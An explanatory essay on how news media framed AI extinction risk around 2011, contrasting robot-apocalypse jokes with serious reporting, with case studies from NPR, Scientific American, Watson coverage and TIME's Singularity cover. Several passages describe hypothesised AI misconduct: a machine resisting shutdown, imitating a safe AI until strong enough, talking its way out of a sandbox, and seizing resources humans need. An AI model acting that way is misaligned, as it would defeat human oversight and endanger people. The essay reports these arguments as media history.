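# How the news media have covered AI risk: robot-apocalypse jokes, serious reporting and their effect on public concern

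## What is a media frame, and what were reporters being asked to report?

News coverage of AI risk deals with the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could do enormous harm, up to the extinction of humanity. Novelists, mathematicians and philosophers made versions of this claim long before many reporters took an interest in it. When reporters did, they often mentioned films such as *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills astronauts. TIME magazine put a related idea, the Singularity, on its cover in February 2011, and extinction from AI later became a regular news subject. Scholars have counted what journalists printed and tested what readers take from it. Whether the warnings are correct is a separate question, since reporters can mock a true warning or report a false one seriously.

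### Frames

Researchers who study the news call the angle of a story its frame: what the writer presents as the problem, whom the writer blames, and how seriously the reader should take it. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some parts of a matter and making them more salient, meaning easier for an audience to notice, understand and remember. Much later work starts from this definition. A writer can use that selection to define a problem, say what causes it, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American reporters did all four during the cold war when they presented foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be atheist aggressors, and offered US support for the other side as the answer. A story need not do all four, and many of its sentences do none of them.

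An invented example may help. On a Saturday in 2011 a researcher from a small charity gives a talk in a hotel ballroom. One reporter files this:

> *Hasta la vista, humanity?* Be nice to your toaster. Three hundred people gave up their Saturday to hear that machines cleverer than us may turn up this century and finish us off, not out of spite but because they will want our electricity for something else. The cure is more research, and donations are welcome. A computer science professor in the audience called the idea far-fetched. The Terminator was unavailable for comment.

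Another reporter, who sat through the same talk, files this:

> *Researcher calls for work on risks from smarter-than-human AI.* A researcher told an audience of 300 on Saturday that machines that outthink people may arrive this century and could cause human extinction. The researcher argued that such a machine would need no ill will and might simply use the energy people depend on for something else. The researcher asked for donations to fund work on preventing this. A computer science professor at the talk called the idea far-fetched.

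Both reporters give the same accurate facts, including the professor's objection. In the joke, the problem is a roomful of people who think a film plot will come true. The implied cause is too much science fiction, the judgment is that these people are harmless cranks, and the sensible response is to laugh and give them no money. In the straight report, the problem is a possible catastrophe, the cause is a machine that would put our energy to other uses, and the remedy is research. The professor's remark ends the joke, but in the report it is one side of a dispute. Entman warned journalists that they can follow the rules of objectivity, including reporting opposing facts, and still leave most readers with a single dominant reading.

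The joke uses a robot-apocalypse frame, in which the writer presents AI danger through killer machines from films to amuse or thrill readers. The straight report uses a serious-risk frame, in which the writer treats the danger as a claim to be weighed like other risks, with reasons, experts and opponents. The choice of frame doesn't change how likely the researcher is to be right.

Wording alone can greatly change people's choices. Entman's main illustration is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72% chose A. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same options in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the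 certain option when it was worded as a programme under which 400 people would die.

That is a framing effect in the strict sense, a change in opinion caused by the presentation alone. That effect is usually hard to isolate in news stories, because stories with different frames usually also differ in what they leave out, and Entman counts omission as part of framing. So if readers of a serious article come away more worried than readers of a jokey one, the serious article's extra reasons may be as much the cause as its tone.

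### Agendas

The amount of coverage may matter as well as the angle. Agenda-setting is the effect of the amount of coverage on how important the public thinks an issue is. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press may often fail to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested the idea on the 1968 US presidential campaign. Interviewers asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, what they thought the key issues were, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, the researchers collected campaign coverage from the nine sources that supplied nearly all the town's political news, and sorted it by topic. The emphasis on each main issue in the prominent stories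 had a correlation of 0.967 with the voters' emphasis, where 1 is a perfect match.

I would not lean too hard on that number, a careful reader might say, and with some reason.

The tables list only five main issues, and a correlation near 1 is more likely to arise by chance with so few points. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations do not prove agenda-setting. Voters and editors might have been reacting to the same events, or editors might have been covering what their audience already cared about. They thought both explanations unlikely, since most voters see a national campaign only through the media, and journalists and their audiences usually disagree about what counts as news. But they compared voters as a group with overall coverage, and did not link any individual's opinions to what that person had read.

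Framing and agenda-setting can have opposite effects on how people see AI danger. A hundred jokes about killer robots might make it seem more important if the amount of coverage matters more, or silly if the angle does. The two ideas have also grown closer. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how scholars moved from studying the prominence of issues to studying which attributes of an issue the news emphasizes.

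### Counting texts and testing readers

In a content analysis, researchers gather a defined set of stories and write rules for coding what each one contains, such as whether it mentions a film robot or quotes a critic. They check that different coders reach the same answers, then count the results. This can show how many stories about AI danger mentioned the Terminator in a given year, and whether the share rose or fell.

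Content analysis cannot establish how readers interpreted the stories. Entman complained that coders often add up positive and negative remarks as though all were equally prominent, so a headline counts the same as an aside near the end. Even a well-measured frame may have little influence, because readers bring their own ideas to a story. For example, a reader who already expects machines to rebel may think a story is about a rebellion even if it doesn't describe one.

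To test cause and effect, researchers use survey experiments. They might randomly assign 1,000 people to read the toaster joke and another 1,000 to read the straight report, then ask everyone how much AI worries them. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and taste in films, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the texts. Later experiments on film imagery follow this design. Its weakness is that people usually read one text because a researcher asked them to, then answer minutes later without seeing a competing story.

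The claim that jokes held down public concern about AI therefore needs evidence both that editors printed them often and that they made readers less concerned. Jokes that sharply lower concern in an experiment can't have had much effect on the public if editors rarely printed them, and neither can common jokes that didn't change readers' views. The effect also has to last after the experiment ends.

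### The argument for danger

The warning that reporters encountered in 2011 began with an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

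People who quote the passage often leave out that proviso. The philosopher David Chalmers stops just before it in *The Singularity* (2010). MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* also leaves it out, even though MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity called the Singularity Institute until 2013) was trying to interest people in the danger. However, Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

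Chalmers split the argument into premises that a critic could challenge separately. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. The argument also assumes that we can measure intelligence and compare it between very different systems, and Chalmers accepts that somebody might deny this.

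Speed is another weak point. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) concede that a machine improving itself may run into diminishing returns after the easiest improvements. They still expected a fast intelligence explosion, partly because plenty of computer hardware might already be available when somebody wrote the right software. Experts of the period also disagreed about when machines would reach the human level, and whether they ever would. MIRI lists forecasts of human-level AI or something beyond it that range from 2030 to the next century or later, and reports that 41% of participants at a 2006 AI conference said machines would never reach the human level.

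An intelligence explosion might bring cures for diseases and an end to poverty, as Chalmers points out. The claim that it could lead to extinction needs a further argument, which Yudkowsky and colleagues give under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". Their argument is roughly that a powerful AI will tend to pursue some goal, and nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, which people also need to stay alive. Unless the AI's goal gives it a reason to leave people enough, it may take what they need, and an AI far more capable than its makers would be very hard to stop. In their example, AIs harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some purpose of their own.

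On this account, the machine need not feel anything about people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, and his colleagues dismiss as science fiction a "robot rebellion" by machines that resent their low status. MIRI allows that somebody could build a malevolent machine, but thinks designers are more likely to choose a goal that looks safe and turns out not to be. A machine told to maximise human happiness, for instance, might rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars, because that is easier. The FAQ also quotes Yudkowsky's line that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but people are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

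The distinction matters to reporters because the two stories are open to different objections. A sceptic can answer the story of the hateful robot by saying that computers have no feelings, but has to answer the story of the indifferent machine by disputing the claims about its goals. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that a superintelligent machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in. The Institute replies that a machine has reason to preserve itself whatever its goal, since it can't reach the goal after someone has switched it off. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, a dangerous AI might imitate a safe one until it was strong enough not to need to. A reporter looking for an openly hostile robot would miss such an AI.

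### Who was making the claim

Very few people worked on this. When asked who was studying how to make such a machine safe, MIRI named itself, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, and "a few other researchers such as David Chalmers". The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, ran a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit and took in visiting fellows. In 2010 it said it was too small to do all the needed research. It wanted work on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose good intentions stay stable while it rewrites itself. It did not ask for a ban. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because everybody stood to gain so much from the technology.

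Reporters would have had some trouble finding a neutral professor to interview. Chalmers observed that academics had mostly ignored the subject and that the discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and the Institute's own workshops. He suggested that the idea's speculative flavour might explain the neglect, which he called a shame.

The name "Singularity" did not help either, because it was already attached to a much better-known person with a much happier message, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's forecasts that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Kurzweil bases these dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, an exponential trend in technology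 that is supposed to make the Singularity inevitable. Danger had a small part in his message, though in a book of the late 1990s he answers "Yeah, basically" when an imaginary reader asks whether we are risking the survival of the human race.

Like Kurzweil, the Singularity Institute used the word "singularity," and Yudkowsky had once predicted a date for it. His 1996 essay extrapolated from computer speeds to a singularity by 2021, but he later marked the essay obsolete. By 2010 the Institute's position was that AI is mainly a software problem, that nobody knows the date, and that the outcome is open. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that if the outcome were already settled, there would be no point in trying to intervene. The Institute was asking for help with a problem rather than offering a timetable, as Kurzweil did. Outsiders still confused the two. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary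 Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a science journalist recalls that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because the journalist had taken him for a disciple of Kurzweil.

### Fiction told it first

Reporters had some reason to bring films into stories about AI risk, because the idea has long been tied to fiction. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a Czech play of 1921 in which the robots grow in power and kill every human but one. In John W. Campbell's short story "The Machine" (1935), published thirty years before Good's paper, a thinking machine sets about building a better machine. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in this sense in 1983. Good remarked that people outside science fiction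 seldom raised the problem of control, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Stanley Kubrick in turn consulted Good for *2001*, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

Entman's account of framing helps explain why the comparison is so tempting. Writers can make a point salient by tying it to a symbol their audience already knows, and readers who see a picture of the Terminator know at once that the story is about machines that kill. But the picture also suggests a metal body, a war and a villain, and the Institute's argument doesn't depend on any of these.

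Other stories fit that argument better. In 1984 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky compared the danger to the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw, tales in which a servant or a charm does exactly what someone asked, with terrible results. He gave HAL as a similar example, a machine that decides its makers cannot properly appreciate the mission they gave it.

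## How did journalists cover AI risk in 2011?

Journalists who wrote about dangerous AI around 2011 took roughly four approaches. Some made jokes, some wrote mainly about the believers, as a cult or as likeable eccentrics, and a few sounded alarmed. Others respectfully explained what the speakers thought and left readers to judge. Joking and alarmed writers both tended to use the robot-apocalypse frame because they drew on the same films. Respectful reports did not always use the serious-risk frame, since a writer can treat the Singularity respectfully without mentioning that it might kill people.

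The pieces below are a selection. Several date from 2008 to 2010, and some are book reviews or blog posts rather than news. The selection shows that each kind of story existed and how writers built it, but not which kind was most common or how many people read it.

### NPR visits the Institute

On 11 January 2011 the American public radio network NPR broadcast a short report by Martin Kaste on its news programme *All Things Considered*. Its title borrowed Good's phrase about humanity's last invention. Kaste was still covering the subject in 2025, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*.

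Kaste began and ended his report at the Singularity Institute's apartment in Berkeley, California. He played clips from *2001* and *The Terminator*, then immediately told listeners that people at the Institute hate it when you quote *Terminator*. Listeners heard the core of the Institute's argument in Yudkowsky's remark about atoms. To check the Institute's claims, Kaste turned to Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher. Horvitz had set up a 2009 meeting at Asilomar in California on the long-term effects of AI, and the New York Times had reported on the meeting.

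Listeners could interpret most of this in two ways. Horvitz made the Institute look small, because he was the established scientist brought in to give a sober view, but he had also thought the subject worth a meeting. The apartment was a fair detail to include. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Institute staff the following month, and his published notes record that visiting fellows received room and board and that the staff were thinking of upgrading their "living/working facilities" (Karnofsky, 2011). But although every fact was correct, starting and ending the story in the apartment left a different impression than mentioning it halfway through would have, which is an example of what Entman calls selection and salience.

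Singularity Hub, a technology news site, could not tell whether Kaste was warning listeners or mocking the Institute.

Readers of LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, were happier with the segment. A member writing as arundelo (2011) linked to it in *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*. In the top-rated reply, a commenter wrote that Kaste had taken the idea more seriously than previous coverage had, and liked the suggestion that mainstream AI researchers were starting to think about the dangers, even if the Institute came across as fringe. Another commenter ranked the segment above a recent piece by the science writer Carl Zimmer and thought it more pessimistic, "but not unrealistically so".

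The commenter who had praised the segment also cringed when Yudkowsky said "intergalactic civilization" on air, thinking the phrase too close to science fiction for even the brightest NPR listeners. Another person disliked the opening with HAL because a film is not evidence. A third worried that talk of the end of the world would make listeners picture the Institute's staff in tinfoil hats, and would have preferred to start with mass unemployment.

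I'd give the praise limited weight as evidence of what the general audience took away, because these readers already knew the argument about atoms and could recognise it from a single sentence. Their phrase "more seriously than previous coverage" also largely reflects the coverage they were used to. The two reactions do show that informed people who heard the same few minutes of radio disagreed about its frame. A researcher coding the segment for a content analysis would have had the same trouble deciding how it was framed.

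### The case for ridicule

Kaste left his own opinion open, but the science journalist John Horgan stated his in *Singularity Schtick*, a 2010 column for Scientific American's blog network. The New York Times had just run a long business story about Kurzweil, which Horgan called an "enormous puff piece" on the Singularity "cult", adding that "cult" was his word and not the newspaper's. He also used a nickname then in circulation, "rapture of the geeks", and described the Singularity Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil in 2008, as "a revival meeting for the faithful".

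Horgan backed his insults with arguments. He thought the Times had implied that the Singularity deserves respect because clever and successful people believe in it. He replied that he knew clever and successful Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. He also disputed Kurzweil's claim that engineers will soon be able to copy the brain. Kurzweil reasoned that the brain's design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, a manageable amount of complexity. Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists had spent a decade or two finding more complexity at every level. He added that medicine had gained little from the decoding of the human genome in the ten years since President Clinton announced it, and that attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease kept failing. Finally, he questioned the motive and wondered whether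 Kurzweil still believed any of what he said. Kurzweil sold books, lectures, films and health supplements, and had helped found a "Singularity University" whose courses cost as much as $25,000.

The point about famous believers is sound, and it applies to the Institute's rich backers as much as to Kurzweil's. The point about the brain is relevant to how soon people could build AI by copying one, but not very relevant to a machine built some other way, and it has nothing to do with what goals a very capable machine would have. Horgan criticizes ideas about immortality and Kurzweil's timetable, but never mentions the danger. But the charity that was worried about extinction had "Singularity" in its name, and a reader of Horgan's column who later came across it could easily have assumed it promoted the same faith. One of the LessWrong commenters made a related complaint, that the name was a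 bad choice for a charity that wanted academics to listen.

Some journalists used a gentler version of the same frame and treated the believers as a curious social movement. The Canadian magazine Maisonneuve published a long example in 2010, *The Intelligent Universe*, whose writer had gone to the 2009 Summit in New York. The article describes "Homo Sapiens Siliconis" t-shirts, a Canadian immortality activist and a physicist who relights half a cigarette on the pavement outside. It also explains the argument well. The writer asks readers to imagine a superintelligence that makes paperclips and, without disliking anybody, can rearrange any matter near it, "including, quite possibly, you". The writer also distinguishes Yudkowsky from Kurzweil, and describes Yudkowsky putting hostile questions to Kurzweil from the audience at futurist meetings.

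The Maisonneuve writer had real objections. Institute staff said that an AI which started with good values would keep them, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a killer. They also said not to judge a superintelligence by human standards, but the writer found it hard to think of anything more human than Gandhi's values. The writer also asked who would choose the values, given that Kurzweil advised the US Department of Defense and that the investor Peter Thiel paid many of the bills. That is a serious political question, but it is separate from whether the machine would be dangerous, and a writer covering a movement naturally drifts towards it. The physicist with the cigarette, Giulio Prisco, said he could accept being told that the Singularity was impossible or undesirable, but he couldn't stand being called a naïve science fiction geek.

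### Watson and the computer overlords

In February 2011, the month of TIME's Singularity cover, IBM's computer Watson played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* against the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter over three evenings, ending on 16 February. Oberman (2011), in *Computer creams human 'Jeopardy!' champs*, reported final scores of $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Jennings, who could see that he had lost, wrote on his answer screen, "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords."

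The line spread quickly. Oberman quoted it in the second paragraph, noting that Jennings wrote it "cheekily". *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011), a New York Times report, said in its first sentence that the humans surrendered "meekly" and quoted the line in the next paragraph. The Indian broadcaster NDTV republished that report. *What Is Champion?* (Moseman, 2011), a post for the science magazine Discover, quoted the Times paragraph after joking about "carbon-based life forms".

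The loser of the contest made the joke himself, on camera, at the moment of defeat, so it would be unfair to put the coverage down to mocking journalists. Reporters had good reason to quote him, and they were not dismissing a warning, since no researcher had claimed that Watson was dangerous. In Language Log's *Could Watson parse a snowclone?*, the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the line to a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons* in which the news anchor Kent Brockman, briefly and wrongly believing in a master race of giant space ants, surrenders too soon. Zimmer used the joke to argue against hype about Watson's supposed ability to understand language.

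Writers had been using the "overlords" line before Watson, sometimes as the headline for a serious piece. The blog post *I for one welcome our new robotic overlords* (2008) is about Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, who had warned a British defence institute that automated military robots "pose a threat to humanity". The blogger agreed with Sharkey, and thought that a *Matrix*-style robot takeover was unlikely this century but that an enemy might capture or hack the robots much sooner.

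The libertarian magazine Reason also put a joking headline on a serious article in 2009. In *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, its science correspondent Ronald Bailey reported the Institute's worry that an AI might get rid of people because their matter was "not optimally arranged to achieve their goals". He also reported that Chalmers suggested running a self-improving AI inside a leak-proof computing environment and letting it out only if it turned out to be nice. Kurzweil objected that people would have to look inside to check, and that the AI would then notice them and talk its way out. A coder who read only headlines would classify Bailey's article as a joke, even though the text is respectful.

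Alarm was less common in the Watson coverage, and was usually expressed with humor. *What is Global Thermonuclear War?*, on the technology site Neowin, described an "almost palpable sense of anxiety" in the applause for Watson. It reported that people across the web were mentioning Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the second half of its headline said the article would explain why Watson isn't Skynet. A writer for the culture site Autostraddle said that worry about humanity's fate after the Singularity had suddenly entered common consciousness "thanks to Jeopardy", and told readers that they should be concerned. The same writer admitted to having watched too many episodes in a row of *The Sarah Connor Chronicles*, a television series based on *Terminator*. It is unclear how much of that alarm was serious.

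The more serious writers mostly discussed subjects other than AI risk. National Geographic's *Watson Wins Jeopardy!* (2011) is a technical report about a machine with nearly 3,000 processors, in which computer scientists explain that Watson might be a major advance because it combines several techniques rather than relying on one. A list of Watson coverage compiled by History of Information includes a New York Times opinion column by the literary scholar Stanley Fish on what Watson lacked compared with a human brain, and a reply by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Sean Dorrance Kelly, who disagreed with Fish about the machine's limits. Markoff raised a social worry about jobs, writing that intelligent machines would "perhaps inevitably, replace some" humans.

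These were reasonable subjects. David Ferrucci, who led the team that built Watson, later said in Axios' *Looking back at Watson's 2011 "Jeopardy!" win* (2021) that the system was making linguistic predictions with no really deep interpretation behind them. Honest reporting on Watson, the best machine of 2011, therefore tended to make the idea of computer overlords seem sillier. It also gave readers little reason to think about the machines in the Institute's argument, which did not exist yet.

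### A summer novel and an autumn conference

Doubleday published *Robopocalypse*, a novel by Daniel H. Wilson about a war between humans and robots, in June 2011. Wilson has a doctorate in robotics and had already written *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*. In an interview for a Carnegie Mellon University piece also titled *Robopocalypse*, he said he wanted to examine the fear of depending too much on technology and to use all the man-machine scenarios he had dreamed up over the years. The book became a bestseller. Steven Spielberg had bought the film rights before Wilson finished writing it.

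Reviewers joked about the novel. Ron Charles (2011), the Washington Post's fiction editor, hated it and called it "a literary version of Windows Me", after an unreliable Microsoft operating system. He added that nobody could stop it, "as with the inevitable robot rebellion". Five months after Kaste's segment, NPR ran a kinder review by Glen Weldon, headlined *Bad 'Bots, Bad 'Bots, Whatcha Gonna Do?* (2011). In the story, a computer intelligence called Archos tells its creator, minutes after coming online, that humanity has fulfilled its destiny by creating its successor. It then turns household robots, self-driving cars and toys into killers. Weldon suspected that Hollywood had noticed how the book exploits anxieties about artificial intelligence, and found that "very, very marketable".

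These two reviewers were right to judge a thriller as a thriller, and their reviews shouldn't be held to the standards of science reporting. But they show that in the summer of 2011, newspapers and radio could present the idea that machines might exterminate humanity as light entertainment, even when it came from an author with credentials in robotics. Archos is also the kind of openly hostile machine that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had tried to get people to stop imagining.

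Several writers described the Singularity Institute's 2011 Summit, held in New York on 15 and 16 October, so their accounts are useful to compare.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, gave a talk there and then wrote *In the Year 9595* for the January 2012 issue of Scientific American. He was "both inspired and skeptical". His "baloney-detection alarm" went off because, he wrote, forecasters always seem to place the biggest event in history within their own lifetimes rather than in, say, the year 7510. He thought human-level AI was centuries away and predicted that the Singularity would always be ten years away. He also mentioned a talk by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who said that scientists could not explain how a roundworm "thinks" even with a complete wiring diagram of its nervous system.

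HuffPost UK's *The Rise Of The Intelligent Machine* (2011) claimed that the Singularity actually began in 2011. Its evidence included Watson, self-driving cars and Adam, a computer system in Wales that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast. These examples made the writer's heart beat faster, but "Not in fear, mind you." Friends responded to such talk with "freaky", "scary" and occasionally "run for the hills", and the writer wondered whether Hollywood had conditioned them. *The future cometh* (2011), on the science news site Phys.org, was graver. It asked whether humans will have to merge with technology to remain "the crown of creation", or whether sentient AI will take that place.

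The conference produced one sceptical column, one enthusiastic column and one respectful report. Neither Shermer nor the HuffPost writer set out the argument that an indifferent machine could kill everyone, although the charity hosting the conference was set up to deal with that possibility. The hosts were partly responsible. According to Bailey's account of the 2009 Summit, speakers there discussed uploading minds to computers and defeating ageing, and Thiel asked the audience to vote on which of seven scenarios worried them most. Bailey estimated that roughly 5% chose the one in which the Singularity arrives and robots kill everybody. About 30% chose the one in which the Singularity takes too long, which Thiel said was his worry too. Reporters who went to the Summit and didn't write about extinction may simply have been reflecting what the people there talked and worried about.

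### A physicist hears the warning

People could also hear about AI risk outside the press. On 30 August 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told a conference in Copenhagen that people would soon build an AI superior to humans and that it might wipe them out. According to the Institute staff whom Karnofsky interviewed, Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to this view, found none, and become a donor.

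The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder attended the talk and wrote about it the next day on her blog, Backreaction, in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). She introduced Tallinn as "not a man of petty worries" and admitted that she knew nothing about the subject. She thought AI would take much longer than Tallinn believed. For her, the hard part was building something that runs as stably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. She suggested making people indispensable to the machines, perhaps as bacteria are to us, but then realized that the machines might start farming people. Her main reply was that an intelligent species would not destroy life without a reason, since life takes time and resources to create. She argued that destruction comes from negligence or stupidity, so the safest AI would be a really intelligent one.

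She then wrote, "Ok, I'm not taking this very seriously." She saw no reason to mind human extinction if a more intelligent species took over, as long as nobody suffered in the transition.

One of Hossenfelder's readers raised the main objection to her argument, using the paperclip machine to argue that a system's intelligence does not determine what it values. Hossenfelder answered that a truly intelligent machine wouldn't turn the whole Earth into one factory, because it would understand that diversity is useful. Varied ecosystems, she said, withstand disturbance better and exploit more niches. Another reader asked why an agent that cares only about paperclips would need diversity. She replied that it would have to improve itself, compete for finite resources and eventually run a science programme to get into space, and that variety would help with all of this.

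But a varied population of paperclip machines might satisfy every one of those needs with no people in it. Her answer works only if intelligence would lead a machine to value human life, or at least to find it useful, and the two sides disagree about that. In the comments she conceded that Tallinn was "raising a good point", though not one that worried her much, and wrote that she would like to see better evidence for her own view than a blog post.

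This is one scientist's blog post, and people use blogs to think aloud. But she heard the warning directly from a sober, well-informed supporter, engaged with it, and still treated it lightly. Her post doesn't mention film robots, though a commenter brought up Skynet. This is weak evidence against the idea that people dismissed AI danger in 2011 only because reporters had taught them to laugh at it.

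### Why reporters wrote this way

None of these journalists explained their choice of frame, so any account of the causes is partly guesswork. The easiest cause to document is the shortage of sources. The Institute had four full-time employees and spent about $500,000 a year when Karnofsky interviewed its staff in February 2011, and Thiel had supplied $250,000 of the previous year's income. Karnofsky agreed that AI could be an existential risk, but he told the staff that he saw few impressive achievements, that their publications were in philosophy, and that the people best placed to assess their arguments were "more or less ignoring" them. If a sympathetic investigator couldn't find independent experts to vouch for the group, a reporter with less time was unlikely to do better. Horvitz was one of the few established figures a reporter could call.

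The staff told Karnofsky that they were trying to publish in academic journals. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director later that year, soon decided that this was probably a poor use of effort. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* he explained that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts and Bostrom's online drafts than read the journals, and that much of the work on a journal article comes after acceptance, when the ideas are already written up. Publishing online may have been a sensible way to reach other researchers, but it did not help science reporters who look for news in journals and call professors for comment.

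Some AI researchers also had a reason to keep their distance. In the LessWrong discussion of the NPR segment, a commenter quoted one, Eray Ozkural, accusing the Institute's supporters of making AI code "look like a nuclear warhead" and asking whether they were trying to stop researchers from getting funding.

Journalists also had no event to report that showed the danger, because no AI system had caused a disaster or come near one. Editors could send someone to a quiz show, a book launch or a conference, but the resulting story would be about a contest, a thriller or a crowd of enthusiasts. The case for worrying about AI was an argument about the future. Kaste had to present it on the radio using sound, and listeners recognise a film clip at once.

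Many writers may also have just thought the claim was wrong. Shermer believed human-level AI was centuries away, and anyone who believes that has little reason to write about extinction as a current risk. This explanation fits the columnists better than the news reporters, who generally kept their opinions to themselves.

Without experts or incidents to draw on, journalists relied on films, and they continued to do so. John Bailey (2014) complained in *Rude mechanicals*, an essay for the Australian magazine Overland, that every discussion of real robots still met with jokes about the Terminator or RoboCop, and that serious journalists asked engineers whether their work would lead to machines harvesting people for "botjuice". Bailey did not side with the Institute either, as he considered an android uprising about as likely as a revolution by chimpanzees.

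## What did TIME's Singularity cover say, and did coverage change after it?

In February 2011 Lev Grossman asked TIME's readers to take the Singularity seriously, but he wrote very little about the possibility that it could kill people. His cover story could therefore make Kurzweil's ideas more respectable without doing the same for AI risk. The timing also weakens the case that the cover changed coverage, because the New York Times had begun publishing more about AI over a year earlier.

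### "The Year Man Becomes Immortal"

Grossman's article appeared online on 10 February, and TIME dated the printed issue 21 February. The cover line was "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", and on the contents page TIME's editors summarised the story as "We're fast approaching the moment when humans and machines merge".

Grossman opened with Kurzweil at 17, playing a piano piece on a 1965 television game show. The panel had to guess his secret, that a computer had composed the music. Grossman then described how Kurzweil had graphed the computing power $1,000 could buy in each year back to 1900, found that it kept doubling every couple of years, and extended the curve forward. By Kurzweil's calculations, Grossman wrote, "the end of human civilization as we know it" was about 35 years away. Grossman meant that people would change beyond recognition, though a reader could take the phrase as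 a warning.

He conceded that ideas involving super-intelligent immortal cyborgs trigger an "intellectual gag reflex", and asked readers to suppress it if they could. He wrote that the Singularity was no more science fiction than a weather forecast, and that it "rewards sober, careful evaluation". As evidence that serious people agreed, he noted that NASA hosted Kurzweil's Singularity University and that Google had helped pay for it. Horgan had attacked this kind of argument the year before, complaining that clever and successful believers do not make a belief more credible.

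Grossman kept his tone light. He described the 2010 Singularity Summit as "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention", Davos being the Swiss resort where politicians and executives meet every January. People handed out pamphlets about founding independent communities at sea, and an android chatted with visitors in a corner. His list of speakers included a magician and an expert on the minds of grey parrots, but not Demis Hassabis or Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind. Both gave talks on machine intelligence that year, according to the programme on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page.

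Much of the article is about avoiding death. Grossman reported that Harvard researchers had reversed signs of ageing in mice with the enzyme telomerase. He quoted the life-extension researcher Aubrey de Grey, who compared an ageing body to a vintage car that a patient owner can keep repairing. Kurzweil, then 62, was taking up to 200 pills and supplements a day to try to live until the Singularity. He also wanted to bring his dead father back to life.

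Grossman gave sceptics a fair hearing. He acknowledged that many people think the Singularity is nonsense, "a Silicon Valley version of the Evangelical story of the Rapture", and wrote that most serious critics ask whether a computer can become intelligent at all. He quoted the biologist Dennis Bray, who had told the Summit that living cells can adopt vastly more states than electronic components can. None of the critics he described argued that people would succeed in building intelligent machines and that this was the problem.

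### A hundred words on danger

The article first mentions danger in a list of guesses about life with smarter machines. People might merge with them, live much longer with their help, or move into them as software. The last guess is "Maybe the computers will turn on humanity and annihilate us." Grossman does not return to the danger until about three-quarters of the way through, where he gives it one paragraph. In it, Kurzweil admits that some risk will always remain, because nobody knows what a highly advanced AI would choose to do. Grossman mentions that the Singularity Institute wants AI to be friendly, and remarks that bringing a superior life-form into your own biosphere is "a basic Darwinian error".

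These passages total about 110 of the article's roughly 4,000 words, or just under 3%. In the next paragraph, Kurzweil argues against banning the technology, saying a ban would require a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground, away from the responsible scientists who need the tools to build defences. Including that paragraph raises the share to about 5%. Life extension gets roughly five times as many words as danger.

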